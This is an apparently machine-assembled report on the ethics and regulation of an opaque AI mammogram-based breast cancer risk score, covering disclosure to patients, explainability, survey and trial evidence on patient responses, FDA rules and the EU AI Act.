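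He thinks advocates exaggerate the danger of attacks on images. The most likely motive is insurance fraud, and simple programs can detect nearly all of the altered images. Nobody asks doctors to warn patients about ransomware, even though it has shut down operating rooms. If a model performs poorly outside the hospitals where it was developed, hospitals should limit its role or not use it, rather than ask patients to accept the risk. Doctors also have biases they don't disclose. Supporters of disclosure reply that patients already know people are biased but may assume that a machine is not.

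Hatherley also rejects a proposed right to refuse any diagnosis that involves AI. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm base this right on patients' rational concerns about the future, such as AI taking control of key institutions. He replies that patients have had equally rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control costs by limiting treatment, and nobody thinks those concerns give patients a right to refuse managed care. As AI becomes part of ordinary X-ray and MRI machines, such a right would also require hospitals to maintain a second set of equipment without AI.

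Another argument for disclosure is that many patients would decide differently if they knew about the AI. Hatherley answers that patients' preferences can't settle what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society, many patients might change their decision if they learned that their doctor was gay, but the doctor would have no duty to tell them. He adds that it is irrational to avoid an algorithm even when it performs better than a human, so a "reasonable patient" would not do so.

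Finally, he worries that disclosure could protect hospitals more than patients. A hospital that should never have used the model might say it had done its duty by telling the patient about the AI. Spector-Bagdady and London similarly argue that consent cannot make it acceptable to use a tool that the doctor has reason to think is faulty.

Others agree with Hatherley that disclosure in advance should not be mandatory, but don't accept all his reasons. *Materiality and practicality*, a published response, finds problems in his argument. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, note that doctors don't usually discuss automatic ECG readers or rule-based risk classifiers with patients, although both affect treatment. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they think telling patients about every AI tool would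 be impractical and might overwhelm them and erode their trust.

Hatherley is right that a general warning about attacks or bias would not help the invented patient much. But his advice to fix or withdraw weak models doesn't help a doctor who already has the patient's score from an authorized product that the guideline accepts. His argument about irrational patients also assumes that the algorithm performs better than the alternative. The validation study did not show that Clairity's score performs better than the older calculators for women under 50, so a woman of 45 who is wary of it is not irrational.

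Even if doctors have no general duty to mention AI, they can still have a duty to tell the patient about this score. She needs to know that the offer of an MRI rests on a single estimate, that the evidence for it is weak at her age, and that nobody can explain it. She would need to know the same about a questionnaire with those faults, so the fact that the score comes from AI is the least important thing to tell her.

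### The question her doctor cannot answer

Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that opaque models undermine shared decisions even when patients know about them. They imagine a network that predicts an aggressive form of breast cancer far more accurately than any expert. It puts the risk for a patient called Mary at 92%, and nobody can say why. Bjerring and Busch think her doctor ought to follow the network because it is more reliable than the doctor. But because the doctor can't answer when Mary asks "why do *I* have such a big risk," they conclude that she can't make an informed decision.

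One objection is that patients validly consent to drugs that work in unknown ways, as London's examples show. Bjerring and Busch reply that a doctor who prescribes such a drug can at least describe the trial participants, how researchers tested the drug and how large its effect was. A network's prediction, by contrast, might depend on hundreds of variables in a combination that makes no sense to anyone. They imagine a combination that includes coffee consumption, hair color and holidays in Italy.

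This reply compares what doctors know from testing the drug with what they don't know about how the network works. Clairity's validation study provides the same kind of test results for the invented patient's score. If test results are enough for consent to a drug with an unknown mechanism, not knowing how the network works can't by itself invalidate consent based on the score. But unlike a drug trial, the validation study did not measure whether people who act on the result are better off, and the patient's doctor should tell her so.

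A patient who doesn't know the reason for the model's prediction is less well informed than the BRCA1 carrier, but people can validly consent under uncertainty if they know what is uncertain. For example, a volunteer in a drug trial consents without knowing whether she will get the drug or a placebo.

In 1989 the physician and ethicist Howard Brody proposed that a doctor has disclosed enough when the patient can follow the doctor's basic thinking and has had her questions answered. Cohen doubts that a doctor using an opaque model could meet this standard if it required explaining how the model reached its result. But Brody's standard concerns the doctor's own thinking, which a doctor can make clear by saying, "I'm suggesting an MRI because of a score I can't explain, and this is how far I trust it."

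Mary's case also exaggerates the pressure on a doctor to defer to the model, because the network in her case is far more accurate than Clairity's score. The invented patient's doctor is free to treat the Clairity score as a reason for a conversation.

In a second version of the example, the network ranks Mary's treatments and puts removal of both breasts first, although she would prefer hormonal treatment. This version is more troubling because a ranking can depend on a judgment about what matters most to her.

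### Whose values are in the number

The ethicist Rosalind McDougall worries that medical AI may have built-in values that the patient doesn't share. Hatherley cites her example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which favored treatments likely to extend life over those likely to make it more comfortable. A patient who would accept a shorter life with fewer side effects might get a recommendation that doesn't suit her, and might not realize that it reflects a choice about values.

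Hatherley replies that a doctor who knows which values are built into the software can discuss them with the patient, and that medical textbooks contain values too. Bjerring and Busch also think this problem is manageable, because the doctor and patient can look for another treatment if the recommended one conflicts with the patient's values.

The worry applies much less to a bare risk figure, such as "3.4% within five years", because it comes without a recommendation and each woman can still set her own threshold for action.

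Someone had to choose what Clairity's model would predict, and it predicts diagnoses, not deaths. A woman who cares mainly about dying could easily mistake a 3.4% chance of diagnosis for her chance of death, which is much lower.

The report's "high risk" label contains a more obvious value judgment. Neither its 3% cutoff nor the guideline's 1.7% cutoff reflects how she feels about a false alarm or a missed cancer. She can apply her own values if her doctor gives her the percentage and explains where the cutoffs come from. If the software reported only "high risk," she could not, and McDougall's worry would apply almost as strongly as to a treatment recommendation.

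### The Oxford proposal

Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, propose that hospitals judge AI by the risk of using it instead of by whether people can understand it. A hospital would first check that there is a scientific case for the tool, then look for practical problems such as outdated equipment or biased data, and finally weigh the tool's harms against its benefits and place it in one of three categories.

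| Category | Example | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk, standard use | AI that reads diagnostic images | Puts it into use and monitors it |
| Moderate risk, innovative use | AI that helps allocate donated livers | Gets ethics approval, keeps staff checking its outputs and compares it with existing care, for example in a randomized trial |
| High risk, experimental use | AI that selects embryos for IVF | Takes the same precautions but starts with early studies of safety and usefulness |

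Allen and colleagues weigh a harm by multiplying its probability, its severity and the uncertainty of both estimates, where uncertainty is 1 divided by confidence. A harm therefore counts double if doctors' confidence in their estimates is only 0.5, which is suitably cautious. But they use the same formula for benefits, so a benefit also counts double when doctors are half as confident in it. A cautious hospital should multiply benefits by confidence instead. This error doesn't necessarily make the proposal unusable, because Allen and colleagues set no numerical boundaries between the categories and expect clinicians to settle hard cases by discussion.

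The risk category of an image-based score would depend on how doctors used it. A score that prompted a discussion of MRI might count as moderate-risk, but the same score would surely be high-risk if doctors used it to select women for preventive surgery. Basing the category on use is an advantage over a rule that simply allows or forbids opaque models. Opacity still matters, though, because doctors can't catch an error in a single patient's score, so a hospital that left interpretability out of its assessment would underestimate the risk.

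Allen and colleagues argue that if patients deal with a system directly, they should be told how much confidence staff have in it and be allowed to refuse it. They say a system that patients don't deal with, such as one for administrative work, can be used without their consent. Clairity's score fits neither description well, because the patient never interacts with the software but receives a prediction about her future. That prediction could change her life, so the clinic should offer her the score as something she can refuse.

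### A patient who would rather not know

Some people don't want to know their risk of a disease they may never get. Cohen notes that courts have rarely considered the matter, but that a right to decide about one's own care seems to include a right to decline information. A woman who orders the score has already decided she wants to know. The difficulty arises when a model scores a scan taken for another purpose. For example, a hospital might scan a man's chest after a car accident and then run a model like Sybil to estimate his risk of lung cancer.

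Genetic laboratories faced this problem earlier. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient's genome for any reason also look for harmful variants in a list of genes, including BRCA1, and report them even if the patient did not want to know. After criticism, the College changed its advice in 2014 to let patients opt out.

Doctors could ask patients beforehand whether they want the information, but Cohen doubts that people can know this before they know what the information is. He compares it to hearing that many people were talking about you yesterday and having to decide whether to find out what they said. The comparison is weaker for a risk score because the doctor can describe the possible results and what each might lead to. The patient can then decide without knowing which result is hers.

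Doctors should ask a patient whether she wants to know her score before anyone computes it. Afterwards, a doctor who has seen a result of 9% would find it hard to give honest advice about screening without revealing it, and the patient may come across it in her online records. She can't ask to hear only good news, because she would then know from silence that the news was bad. She could ask to be told only if her score is above some threshold, as long as she accepts that silence means it is below.

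Respecting her refusal is unlikely to harm anyone else, because an image-based score, unlike a BRCA1 result, gives little information about relatives. The refusal may delay her own diagnosis, and a doctor can tell her so, but the doctor has less reason to press her to hear an unexplained estimate than to tell her about a suspicious lump on the scan.

### A conversation with the invented patient

Ankolekar (2026) suggests in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that a useful explanation should cover what the system recommends and for which decision, how reliable the recommendation is in practical terms, which patients it may serve less well, and what the alternatives are. Clairity's score comes without a recommendation, so the hypothetical patient's doctor must supply one. The conversation might go as follows.

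The doctor tells the patient, "Your mammogram is normal, and the radiologist saw no sign of cancer. A separate computer program used the same images to estimate that you have a 3.4% chance of getting breast cancer in the next five years. Out of 1,000 women with that result, we'd expect about 34 to get breast cancer in that time and 966 not to. For women your age in general, it's closer to 10 in 1,000." The patient asks whether this means she already has cancer. The doctor says that the program can't diagnose cancer, though a tumor too small to see might occasionally raise a score.

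She wants to know how far to trust the number. "The company tested the program on old mammograms from about 44,000 women. If you compare a woman who later got cancer with one who didn't, the program gives the woman who got cancer the higher score about two times in three. That's better than guessing, but it's often wrong. In women under 50, the study didn't show that the percentages were accurate enough. Yours could be too high or too low, and I can't tell you which. Another mammogram on the same day might have given you 2.8% or 4%."

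Then she asks why her risk is high. The doctor answers, "I don't know, and I can't find out from the program. It could be something about your breast tissue, or something unimportant like the way you were standing. I also can't tell whether the number already accounts for nobody in your family having had breast cancer, so I can't adjust it for that." The doctor doesn't guess at a cause, because the patient might remember the guess as a diagnosis.

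They discuss her options. If she carries on with ordinary mammograms, she avoids extra tests, but if she is one of the 34, she may find out later than she could have. An MRI might find a cancer earlier. "In a Swedish trial, offering one MRI to women with high scores from a different program led to about 21 fewer late diagnoses per 1,000 women. But about 63 of every 1,000 women scanned had a biopsy that found no cancer. Those women were more likely than you to have a hidden tumor, so I expect less benefit for you and about as many false alarms. The scan could also find a cancer that would never have harmed you, and you'd probably be treated for it. We don't know whether the scan would help you live longer."

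Tamoxifen might prevent a cancer, but she would have to take it for five years. The doctor says, "If it works as well for women with a score like yours as it did for women under 50 in the main trial, about 12 of those 34 women would avoid cancer. Most of the women in that trial had a close relative with the disease, and nobody has tested the drug in women chosen by a score like yours. It can cause blood clots, strokes and cancer of the womb, though less often at your age than in older women." The doctor asks whether she or anyone in her family has had a clot. When she asks about surgery, the doctor explains that guidelines don't recommend it for a score like hers, and that if 1,000 women with a score like hers had it, about 966 of them would have stayed free of cancer for those five years without it.

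The doctor asks her to explain the result in her own words, to check that she has understood it. She says that she probably won't get cancer in the next five years, that her risk may be higher than average, and that nobody knows why. The doctor then asks whether she would still want the MRI if her real risk were 1.7%, half the reported figure. If she would, doubts about the score's accuracy are no reason to put off the scan. If she wouldn't, her choice depends on a figure the doctor can't vouch for, and she may prefer to continue with ordinary mammograms and talk again next year.

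## How patients respond to an unexplained risk

The hypothetical patient must decide what to do about a risk that nobody can explain to her. Researchers have often asked the public whether medical AI should come with explanations, but they have less often measured what people do after learning their risk. Most of the evidence on behavior comes from genetics.

### Two citizens' juries

In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) asked two citizens' juries in England to choose between accuracy and explanation. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population, and met for five days in 2019. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, argued in small groups and then voted anonymously. For each of four kinds of decision, they could choose a system with a full explanation but lower accuracy than human experts, one with a partial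 explanation and equal accuracy, or one with no explanation but higher accuracy.

| Decision | Less accurate, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

One juror said of the kidney decision, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." Thirteen of the 36 jurors still considered it at least fairly important for a patient to get an explanation of that decision, but only three would give up accuracy for one.

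In the recruitment and criminal justice cases, jurors valued explanations partly because people could use them to do better in future. Some of those who wanted a partial explanation in the stroke case thought it might help patients avoid another stroke. The invented patient has a similar reason to want an explanation, because she is healthy and would like to know whether she can change whatever is raising her risk. The juries' preference for accuracy may therefore be weaker in prevention than for a stroke, which needs treatment at once.

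The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a stroke support worker and a patient waiting for a kidney, while in the other cases they heard from people who would use the systems. Jurors were also told to assume that the unexplained system was better than experts, but Clairity has not shown that its score outperforms even the older calculators in women under 50.

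### Why a Danish survey pointed the other way

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,027 Danish adults for *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. Each respondent answered 12 questions, each time choosing one of three imaginary hospital AI systems or none. The systems differed in six features, and the researchers used the choices to estimate how much each mattered. Whether a doctor had final responsibility carried 46.8% of the weight, explanation 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8% and performance 6.6%.

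The Danish survey's results probably differ from the juries' mainly because the survey included no system that was worse than a doctor. The choices were "equally good," "somewhat better" and "significantly better." In this kind of survey, a feature's weight depends on the gap between its best and worst versions. If all the systems had performed equally well, performance would have had no weight, however much people cared about it.

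An American survey shows how much the results depend on the range of AI performance tested. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 adults to choose between pairs of medical visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash. The AI's performance ranged from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist. Respondents were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit with the best AI than one with the worst, but 19.1 of those points came from the AI matching a general practitioner instead of being worse than one. Having a clinician present added 18.4 points. Without the worst option, performance would have been worth about 13 points, less than the clinician's presence. The survey did not test explanations.

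On the Danish survey's preference scale, going from an explanation as good as a doctor's to none lowered preference by 1.94 points, while going from doctor-level performance to significantly better raised it by only 0.59. The average respondent would have refused to give up the doctor-level explanation for the better performance. But going from an explanation worse than a doctor's to none lowered preference by just 0.57 points, about as much as better performance raised it. This smaller drop is more relevant to a mammogram score, because no available method can explain the score as well as a doctor explains a diagnosis.

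Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, repeated the survey with 596 people in Singapore, again without including an AI that performed worse than a doctor. Responsibility had 31.5% of the weight, explanation 27.7% and performance about 9%. The gap between explanation and accuracy was smaller in a survey of dermatology patients cited in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, where explanation had 26.6% and accuracy 20.6%. However, 41.6% of those patients said they would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached its decision, as is the case for the invented patient.

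### What women say about scores from mammograms

The most direct evidence comes from a survey of 319 patients at four US medical centers, reported in AuntMinnie's *Many women interested in AI-based risk assessment for breast cancer*. About 80% said they would be comfortable with an AI assessing their breast cancer risk from a mammogram, and 31% preferred an assessment based on their personal and family history. But a woman who expects her doctor to explain the score might answer differently if she knew the doctor couldn't, so these answers don't show whether patients would accept an unexplained result.

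Women of the invented patient's age also seem to want to know their risk. In *Priorities for breast cancer risk assessment in UK women under age 50*, 893 participants compared 21 ways of assessing risk with the current system, in which most women have to come forward themselves and doctors rely on family history. Participants preferred all but one of the alternatives.

People are more divided about AI that reads mammograms for existing cancer. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes an Australian survey of 802 people, in which 40% were positive about AI if it improved accuracy, 42% were strongly against it and 18% were concerned. Respondents particularly disliked the idea of AI working without a radiologist. People may object less to an image-based risk score because the radiologist still reads the mammogram.

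Women's stated interest in extra screening may not reliably predict whether they will have it. In the US survey, 90.3% of women at increased risk were interested in extra screening tests. In ScreenTrustMRI, only about a third of the women invited after a high AI score joined the trial. However, joining gave them only an even chance of being assigned an MRI, and most of those assigned one had it.

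### What people do after a genetic risk result

A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate a person's risk of a disease. Anyone with the formula can see how much each variant contributes, but for most variants nobody knows the mechanism. Polygenic scores are therefore the closest well-studied parallel to the invented patient's 3.4%.

Hollands, French and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, combined 18 trials, some of single genes and some of several. They found little sign that genetic risk results motivated people to live more healthily, as some researchers had expected because the information is so personal, or made people fatalistic, as others had feared.

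| Behavior | Participants | Effect of the genetic result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking | 2,663 | Odds ratio 0.92 | 0.63 to 1.35 |
| Healthier diet | 1,784 | 0.12 standard deviations better | 0.00 to 0.24 |
| Physical activity | 1,704 | 0.03 standard deviations worse | 0.13 worse to 0.08 better |

The trials also did not show an effect on drinking, medication use or attendance at screening. Most had weaknesses that could have biased the results, so a small benefit remains possible, especially for diet.

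A more recent Finnish trial, *The impact of supplementing traditional risk information with polygenic risk score*, gave all participants an estimate of their ten-year risk of diabetes and heart disease. For half of them, the estimate also included a polygenic score. About 80 days later, the two groups reported similar exercise, diet and drinking, and similar numbers had sought medical care because of their results.

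Averages like these could hide opposite reactions. If people who got bad news exercised more and people who got good news exercised less, the tested group might look like the untested one. Hollands and colleagues checked for this and found no clear evidence that people who learned they had a risky variant behaved differently from people who learned they didn't. But in a trial of 200 patients described in *Promise and Peril of a Genotype‐First Approach to Mendelian Cardiovascular Disease*, the odds of reporting a change in behavior rose by 52% with each high-risk polygenic result.

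For cancer screening, too, a risk score changes people's intentions more than their behavior. *The acceptability and clinical impact of using polygenic scores for risk-estimation*, a review, found four studies in which people said they were more likely to be screened after getting a polygenic score. Screening did not increase in three studies that measured it. The exception was a prostate cancer study in which 72% of the men with scores in the top tenth were screened. The researchers had invited those men to be screened, so the men did not have to arrange it themselves. The invented patient may also be more likely to have an MRI if her doctor books it than if she reads "discuss next steps" in a report.

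### Polygenic scores and preventive drugs

Kim, Schaid and colleagues report in *Impact of a breast cancer (BC) polygenic risk score (PRS)* that few women at high risk of breast cancer take a preventive drug, even though the drugs cut the risk by half or more in some trials. Many women could reasonably decline, since by the earlier estimate, 82 women with a score of 3.4% would have to take tamoxifen for one to avoid cancer.

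In the GENRE study, Kim and colleagues tested whether a more personal estimate would affect the decision. They enrolled 151 women from breast clinics in the United States and Canada who were already at high risk according to standard calculators. The women's median five-year risk was 3.8%, close to the invented patient's. At the first visit, clinicians gave each woman her standard estimate and discussed the drugs. They then tested her for 77 variants, and at a second visit gave her a new estimate that included the polygenic score.

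The new estimate raised the predicted risk for just over half the women and lowered it for the rest. Among those whose risk went up, 41.9% became more inclined to take a drug, and among those whose risk went down, 46.7% became less inclined. Worry about side effects also influenced their intentions. *Impact of Personalized Genetic Breast Cancer Risk Estimation With Polygenic Risk Scores* reports that the women then largely acted on the new estimate. Of those whose risk was raised, 53.4% started a drug, compared with 20.9% of those whose risk was lowered.

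GENRE had no comparison group without a polygenic score, but inheritance partly substituted for random assignment. The women did not choose their variants or know about them beforehand, so before they got their scores, those whose risk estimates would rise probably felt much the same about taking pills as those whose estimates would fall. The difference in drug use was therefore probably a response to the new estimate, or to what clinicians said about it. The study can't show whether polygenic scores lead more women to take the drugs overall, because the scores encouraged some women to take them and discouraged others.

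The score's effect on drug use faded with time. In *Breast Cancer Polygenic-Risk Score Influence on Risk-Reducing Endocrine Therapy Use*, Stan, Kim and colleagues (2024) report that 58 of the 151 women started a preventive drug, but 22 had stopped within two years, mostly because of side effects. After two years, 39% of the women with a lifetime risk above 40% were taking a drug, compared with 18% of those with a risk between 20% and 40%, and 16% of those at or below 20%.

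GENRE shows that an unexplained number can change women's decisions about a drug. But all of these women were already at high risk for reasons their doctors could name, and the polygenic score only adjusted the estimate. The invented patient has only the number, so she might give it more weight, or she might give it less because nothing else supports it.

### Anxiety and false reassurance

A woman who got her Clairity score in Colorado said in a *New York Times* comment, reprinted by Schwitzer, that it had "added anxiety" after a clean mammogram that would normally have reassured her. The genetic trials suggest that such reactions are not strong or common enough to raise average anxiety. Hollands and colleagues found no increase in anxiety or depression. In *The psychosocial impact of receiving a polygenic risk score*, 18 people interviewed about their prostate cancer scores described little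 short-term effect. But the participants had all volunteered for research, and a woman whose clinic scores her mammogram without asking may be less prepared for a high result.

A low score, by contrast, could falsely reassure a woman and delay a cancer diagnosis. Debra Monticciolo warns that a low score "doesn't mean you won't get cancer. You still need screening." In the large analysis mentioned earlier, about 13 of every 1,000 women whom a model rated as average-risk developed cancer within five years.

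Many women seem reluctant to give up screening even if their risk score is low. In *Feasibility and Acceptability of Personalized Breast Cancer Screening (DECIDO Study)*, researchers gave 387 Spanish women aged 40 to 50 a five-year risk that included a polygenic score. The women liked the idea of more frequent screening for those at high risk, but only about half would accept less screening if their own risk was low. Researchers have not yet established whether women with low image-based scores miss later mammograms.

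GENRE offers some evidence that lower risk estimates influence women's decisions about preventive drugs. Two years later, none of the women whose estimated risk had fallen by 10% or more were taking one, compared with 40% of those whose risk had risen by that much. Declining the drug was reasonable if the lower estimate was right. With an image-based score, false reassurance is a greater danger for a woman whose mother and sister had breast cancer. Clairity's model doesn't use family history, so she could get a score of 1.2% and wrongly conclude that hers no longer matters.

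### Scores bought without a doctor

A woman who buys her score from Everlywell sees the report before any doctor explains it, but most women in the US survey wanted to hear the result from their own doctor. At gynecology clinics, 82.5% wanted to hear it from their gynecologist, and at internal medicine clinics, 63.3% wanted to hear it from their primary care doctor. The Danes' strongest preference was for a doctor to be responsible for the decision, which is also harder to arrange when no doctor ordered the test.

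A recorded explanation may be enough for some women. *A randomized study of 2 risk assessment models* enrolled 663 healthy women with a family history of breast cancer and estimated their risk from several factors, including a polygenic score. Those at average or moderate risk were randomly assigned to hear the result in person or in a video. Both groups worried equally about cancer, though women who heard the result in person were more satisfied. The randomized comparison left out women at high risk, who have the hardest decisions to make. After the explanation, the share of women whose idea of their own risk matched the estimate rose from 47% to 65%, so about a third still misjudged it.

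Someone who buys a risk score may also know little about the harms of the screening that could follow. The women in the DECIDO study understood their own risk well but knew little about false alarms and overdiagnosis. If the invented patient had bought her score, she might ask her doctor for an MRI without knowing that the scan could lead to treatment for a harmless cancer.

No published figures show how many buyers see a doctor, have an MRI, start a drug or skip their next mammogram. In two studies in the review of polygenic scores for cancer, participants planned to share their results with relatives more often than with clinicians. If buyers do the same, some high scores will never reach anyone who can order a scan. Everlywell could find out what its customers did by contacting them a year later, but the results would be a poor guide to women in general, because people who pay for a risk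 score are probably more worried about cancer, or more willing to act, than women whose clinics score every mammogram.

### The same number with a reason

None of these studies shows whether the hypothetical patient would choose differently if her doctor could tell her why her risk was 3.4%. The studies of surgery after uncertain gene variants can't show this either, because those patients already had cancer.

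The nearest test is a 2004 British trial included in a review by Hollands and colleagues. The participants were being assessed for familial hypercholesterolemia, an inherited disorder that causes very high cholesterol. Everyone received the usual diagnosis, cholesterol results and lifestyle advice, and one group also learned whether they had a mutation in the gene that often causes the disorder. The trial measured diet and exercise, and the review's combined trials show no clear effect of genetic information on either. But changing one's diet is very different from taking tamoxifen for five years or having both breasts removed.

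Learning the reason for her risk might make it seem more real to the hypothetical patient and persuade her to take the drug. But if the reason were genetic, she might feel that nothing she did would help, since people tend to see genetic diseases as harder to control.

Researchers could test this with an older calculator, because its reasons are known. They could randomly assign women with the same estimated risk to receive either the percentage alone or the percentage and the factors behind it, then count how many start a drug or have an MRI. A follow-up to GENRE has a target of 737 women, but its main outcome is whether they say they intend to take a drug, according to Mayo Clinic's *GENetic Risk Estimation of Breast Cancer Prior to Decisions on Preventive Therapy*. Measuring the effect on surgery would require a far larger study, because few women with a five-year risk near 3.4% would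 choose it.

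## Regulation, liability and the right to an explanation

US federal rules on medical devices do not entitle the hypothetical patient to an explanation of why a program put her risk at 3.4%. The European Union gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but that right probably would not cover her score.

### What the FDA asks for in place of reasons

The conditions in the FDA's order authorizing Clairity's score also apply to later products of the same type, such as DeepHealth's, so they amount to the US rules for opaque breast cancer scores. They don't require an explanation of individual scores, but they do require evidence that the model performs well. The company must plan its tests in advance, give clinical reasons for its performance goals, and use test data not used in training. It must compare predicted with observed risk across the full range of scores. It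 must also report discrimination and calibration by study site, demographic group and imaging machine, and show that the score remains stable when equipment or positioning changes.

Doctors who cannot check an individual score could reasonably rely on such tests if the model passed them for patients like their own. The order requires performance to generalize across clinically important subgroups. But the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, shows that the agency authorized the score without acceptable calibration in women under 50 or over 65. Those two groups supplied 54% of the exams in the validation study. The FDA relied on the company to monitor the product after sale and to publish the subgroup results in the labeling, which helps only if doctors read them.

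The order also lists the risks and the safeguards the company must use against each. Inaccurate scores require clinical testing, software checks, labeling and monitoring, while over-reliance by doctors and misreading by patients require only labeling and monitoring. Clairity therefore had to test its model before selling it, but did not have to test whether doctors would interpret the result correctly. A warning on the label may not be enough, since the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment followed biased models even when heat maps showed signs that something was wrong.

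Of the ways patients might misread their scores, the FDA was most concerned that a woman with a low score might think her risk negligible and skip screening. But the required warnings are addressed to the clinician who uses the software, and Clairity's application included no specific information on patients' perspectives.

After release, the company must look for changes in performance, find their causes and tell users how well the product currently works. Clairity plans to track changes to mammography machines and shifts in each site's statistics. This could quickly expose some problems, such as a jump in a clinic's average score after a machine is updated. Checking whether 3.4% is the right figure will take longer, because the first women scored in clinical practice will not reach the five-year mark until 2031.

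### The label and the guideline

According to its label, the score does not recommend care and should not be the only basis for a clinical decision. Under the NCCN guideline, however, a score of 1.7% or more is a reason to consider an MRI. For many women, doctors can follow both, because they can weigh the score alongside a family history or an earlier biopsy. But for the invented patient, the score would be the only reason to offer an MRI.

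The FDA expected doctors to act on the score. In its summary, it wrote that doctors can compare the score with thresholds such as the NCCN's when making recommendations. It also listed as a benefit the score's ability to identify women with dense breasts whose risk is high enough to justify extra screening. The FDA cited guideline editions from 2021 and 2022, before the NCCN included image-based scores, so it was referring to thresholds set for older calculators.

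The label and the guideline don't strictly contradict each other, because the label limits what Clairity can claim for its product, and the FDA does not regulate how doctors practice medicine. Clairity supplies a number, the NCCN attaches advice to it, and the doctor is responsible for the decision. But this division allows the NCCN to apply its threshold even to the age groups in which the FDA found the calibration unproven.

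Patients may never hear about the label's limits. *A Breakthrough in Breast Cancer Prevention*, from BCRF, the charity that helped fund the product, describes a score that "can guide personalized follow-up care." That fairly describes how doctors use it, but a reader would not guess that the manufacturer's label disclaims care recommendations.

### How a prescription device reaches a buyer directly

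Everlywell sells the score to women who have no order from their own doctor, although the FDA authorized the software that produces it as a prescription device. US rules allow a company to supply such a device only to a licensed practitioner or on a practitioner's order, but that practitioner doesn't have to be the patient's own doctor. Also, the woman buys only the score, not the software, which an imaging center runs.

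Imaging Technology News (2026) reports that health care providers order and review the score within their existing systems. AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports that patients at one Boston-area site can also request it at a routine mammogram appointment. Neither account says who signs the order when a patient requests the score. It is also unclear who signs for Everlywell's customers. Companies that sell medical tests to consumers often have a partner physician approve the requests. If Everlywell does this, it probably meets the prescription requirement.

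Even so, the arrangement weakens one of the FDA's safeguards, the requirement that the label tell users to consider other clinical information. A physician who approves an online request may know very little about the woman, and her own doctor may not learn of the score until she brings in the report.

### Software whose basis a doctor can review

US law exempts some medical software from FDA regulation partly because a clinician can check it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 sets four conditions, and the software must meet all of them:

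- It does not analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or test results.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation instead of relying primarily on the software.

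The FDA (2026) explains how it interprets these conditions in nonbinding guidance dated 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued earlier that month. One condition excludes software that analyzes images, heart tracings or sets of genetic variants, so an image-based risk score cannot qualify, even with an explanation. AsymMirai, which shows the regions it used, would therefore still need FDA review before a company could sell it for patient care.

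Software that uses a radiologist's written findings can qualify. One of the FDA's examples is software that uses a woman's family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 status to recommend that her doctor consider more frequent mammograms or an added ultrasound. A doctor might respond similarly to an image-based score, but with the software in the FDA's example, the doctor can check each input.

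Another example is a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such a program if it meets the other conditions. The agency would regulate a version that also used genetic variants with no established relevance, or one that predicted an event within the next 24 hours. In an emergency, a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still does not define which decisions are time-critical.

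To let doctors review "the basis" of a recommendation, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the general method (which can be machine learning), the data behind it, and the results of validation studies, including groups in which performance is untested or varies widely. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. The FDA says that understanding how the logic was applied to that patient helps doctors, but the guidance does not clearly require that they be able to follow the calculation. A complex model that used only laboratory results and medical history might therefore qualify even if no doctor could explain its output.

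Under the exemption, the developer of a risk calculator doesn't have to show the FDA that it is well calibrated, including in women under 50. Clairity had to test its model's calibration in that group and publish the disappointing result. A doctor might still trust the calculator more because its inputs are familiar.

The exemption also assumes that doctors who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so. But the FDA warns of over-reliance, which it says includes failing to act because no alert appeared.

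Software that gives recommendations to patients falls outside the exemption. The FDA refers developers of such software to older policies, and Covington lists consumer-facing tools among the subjects that the new guidance largely does not address. There is therefore little specific guidance for scores sold directly to patients, such as Everlywell's.

### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

In the EU, the most explicit right to an explanation is in Article 86 of the AI Act. It applies when an organization, such as a hospital, bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person must also consider the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organization, not the system's developer, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of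 the decision, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III, which concerns uses such as hiring, policing and access to public services. Most AI medical devices count as high-risk under Annex I, which lists product safety laws. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot (2024) conclude in *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (2024)* that Article 86 therefore does not apply to AI medical devices. They find that in health care it covers only decisions about eligibility for essential benefits and services, life and health insurance, emergency calls and emergency triage.

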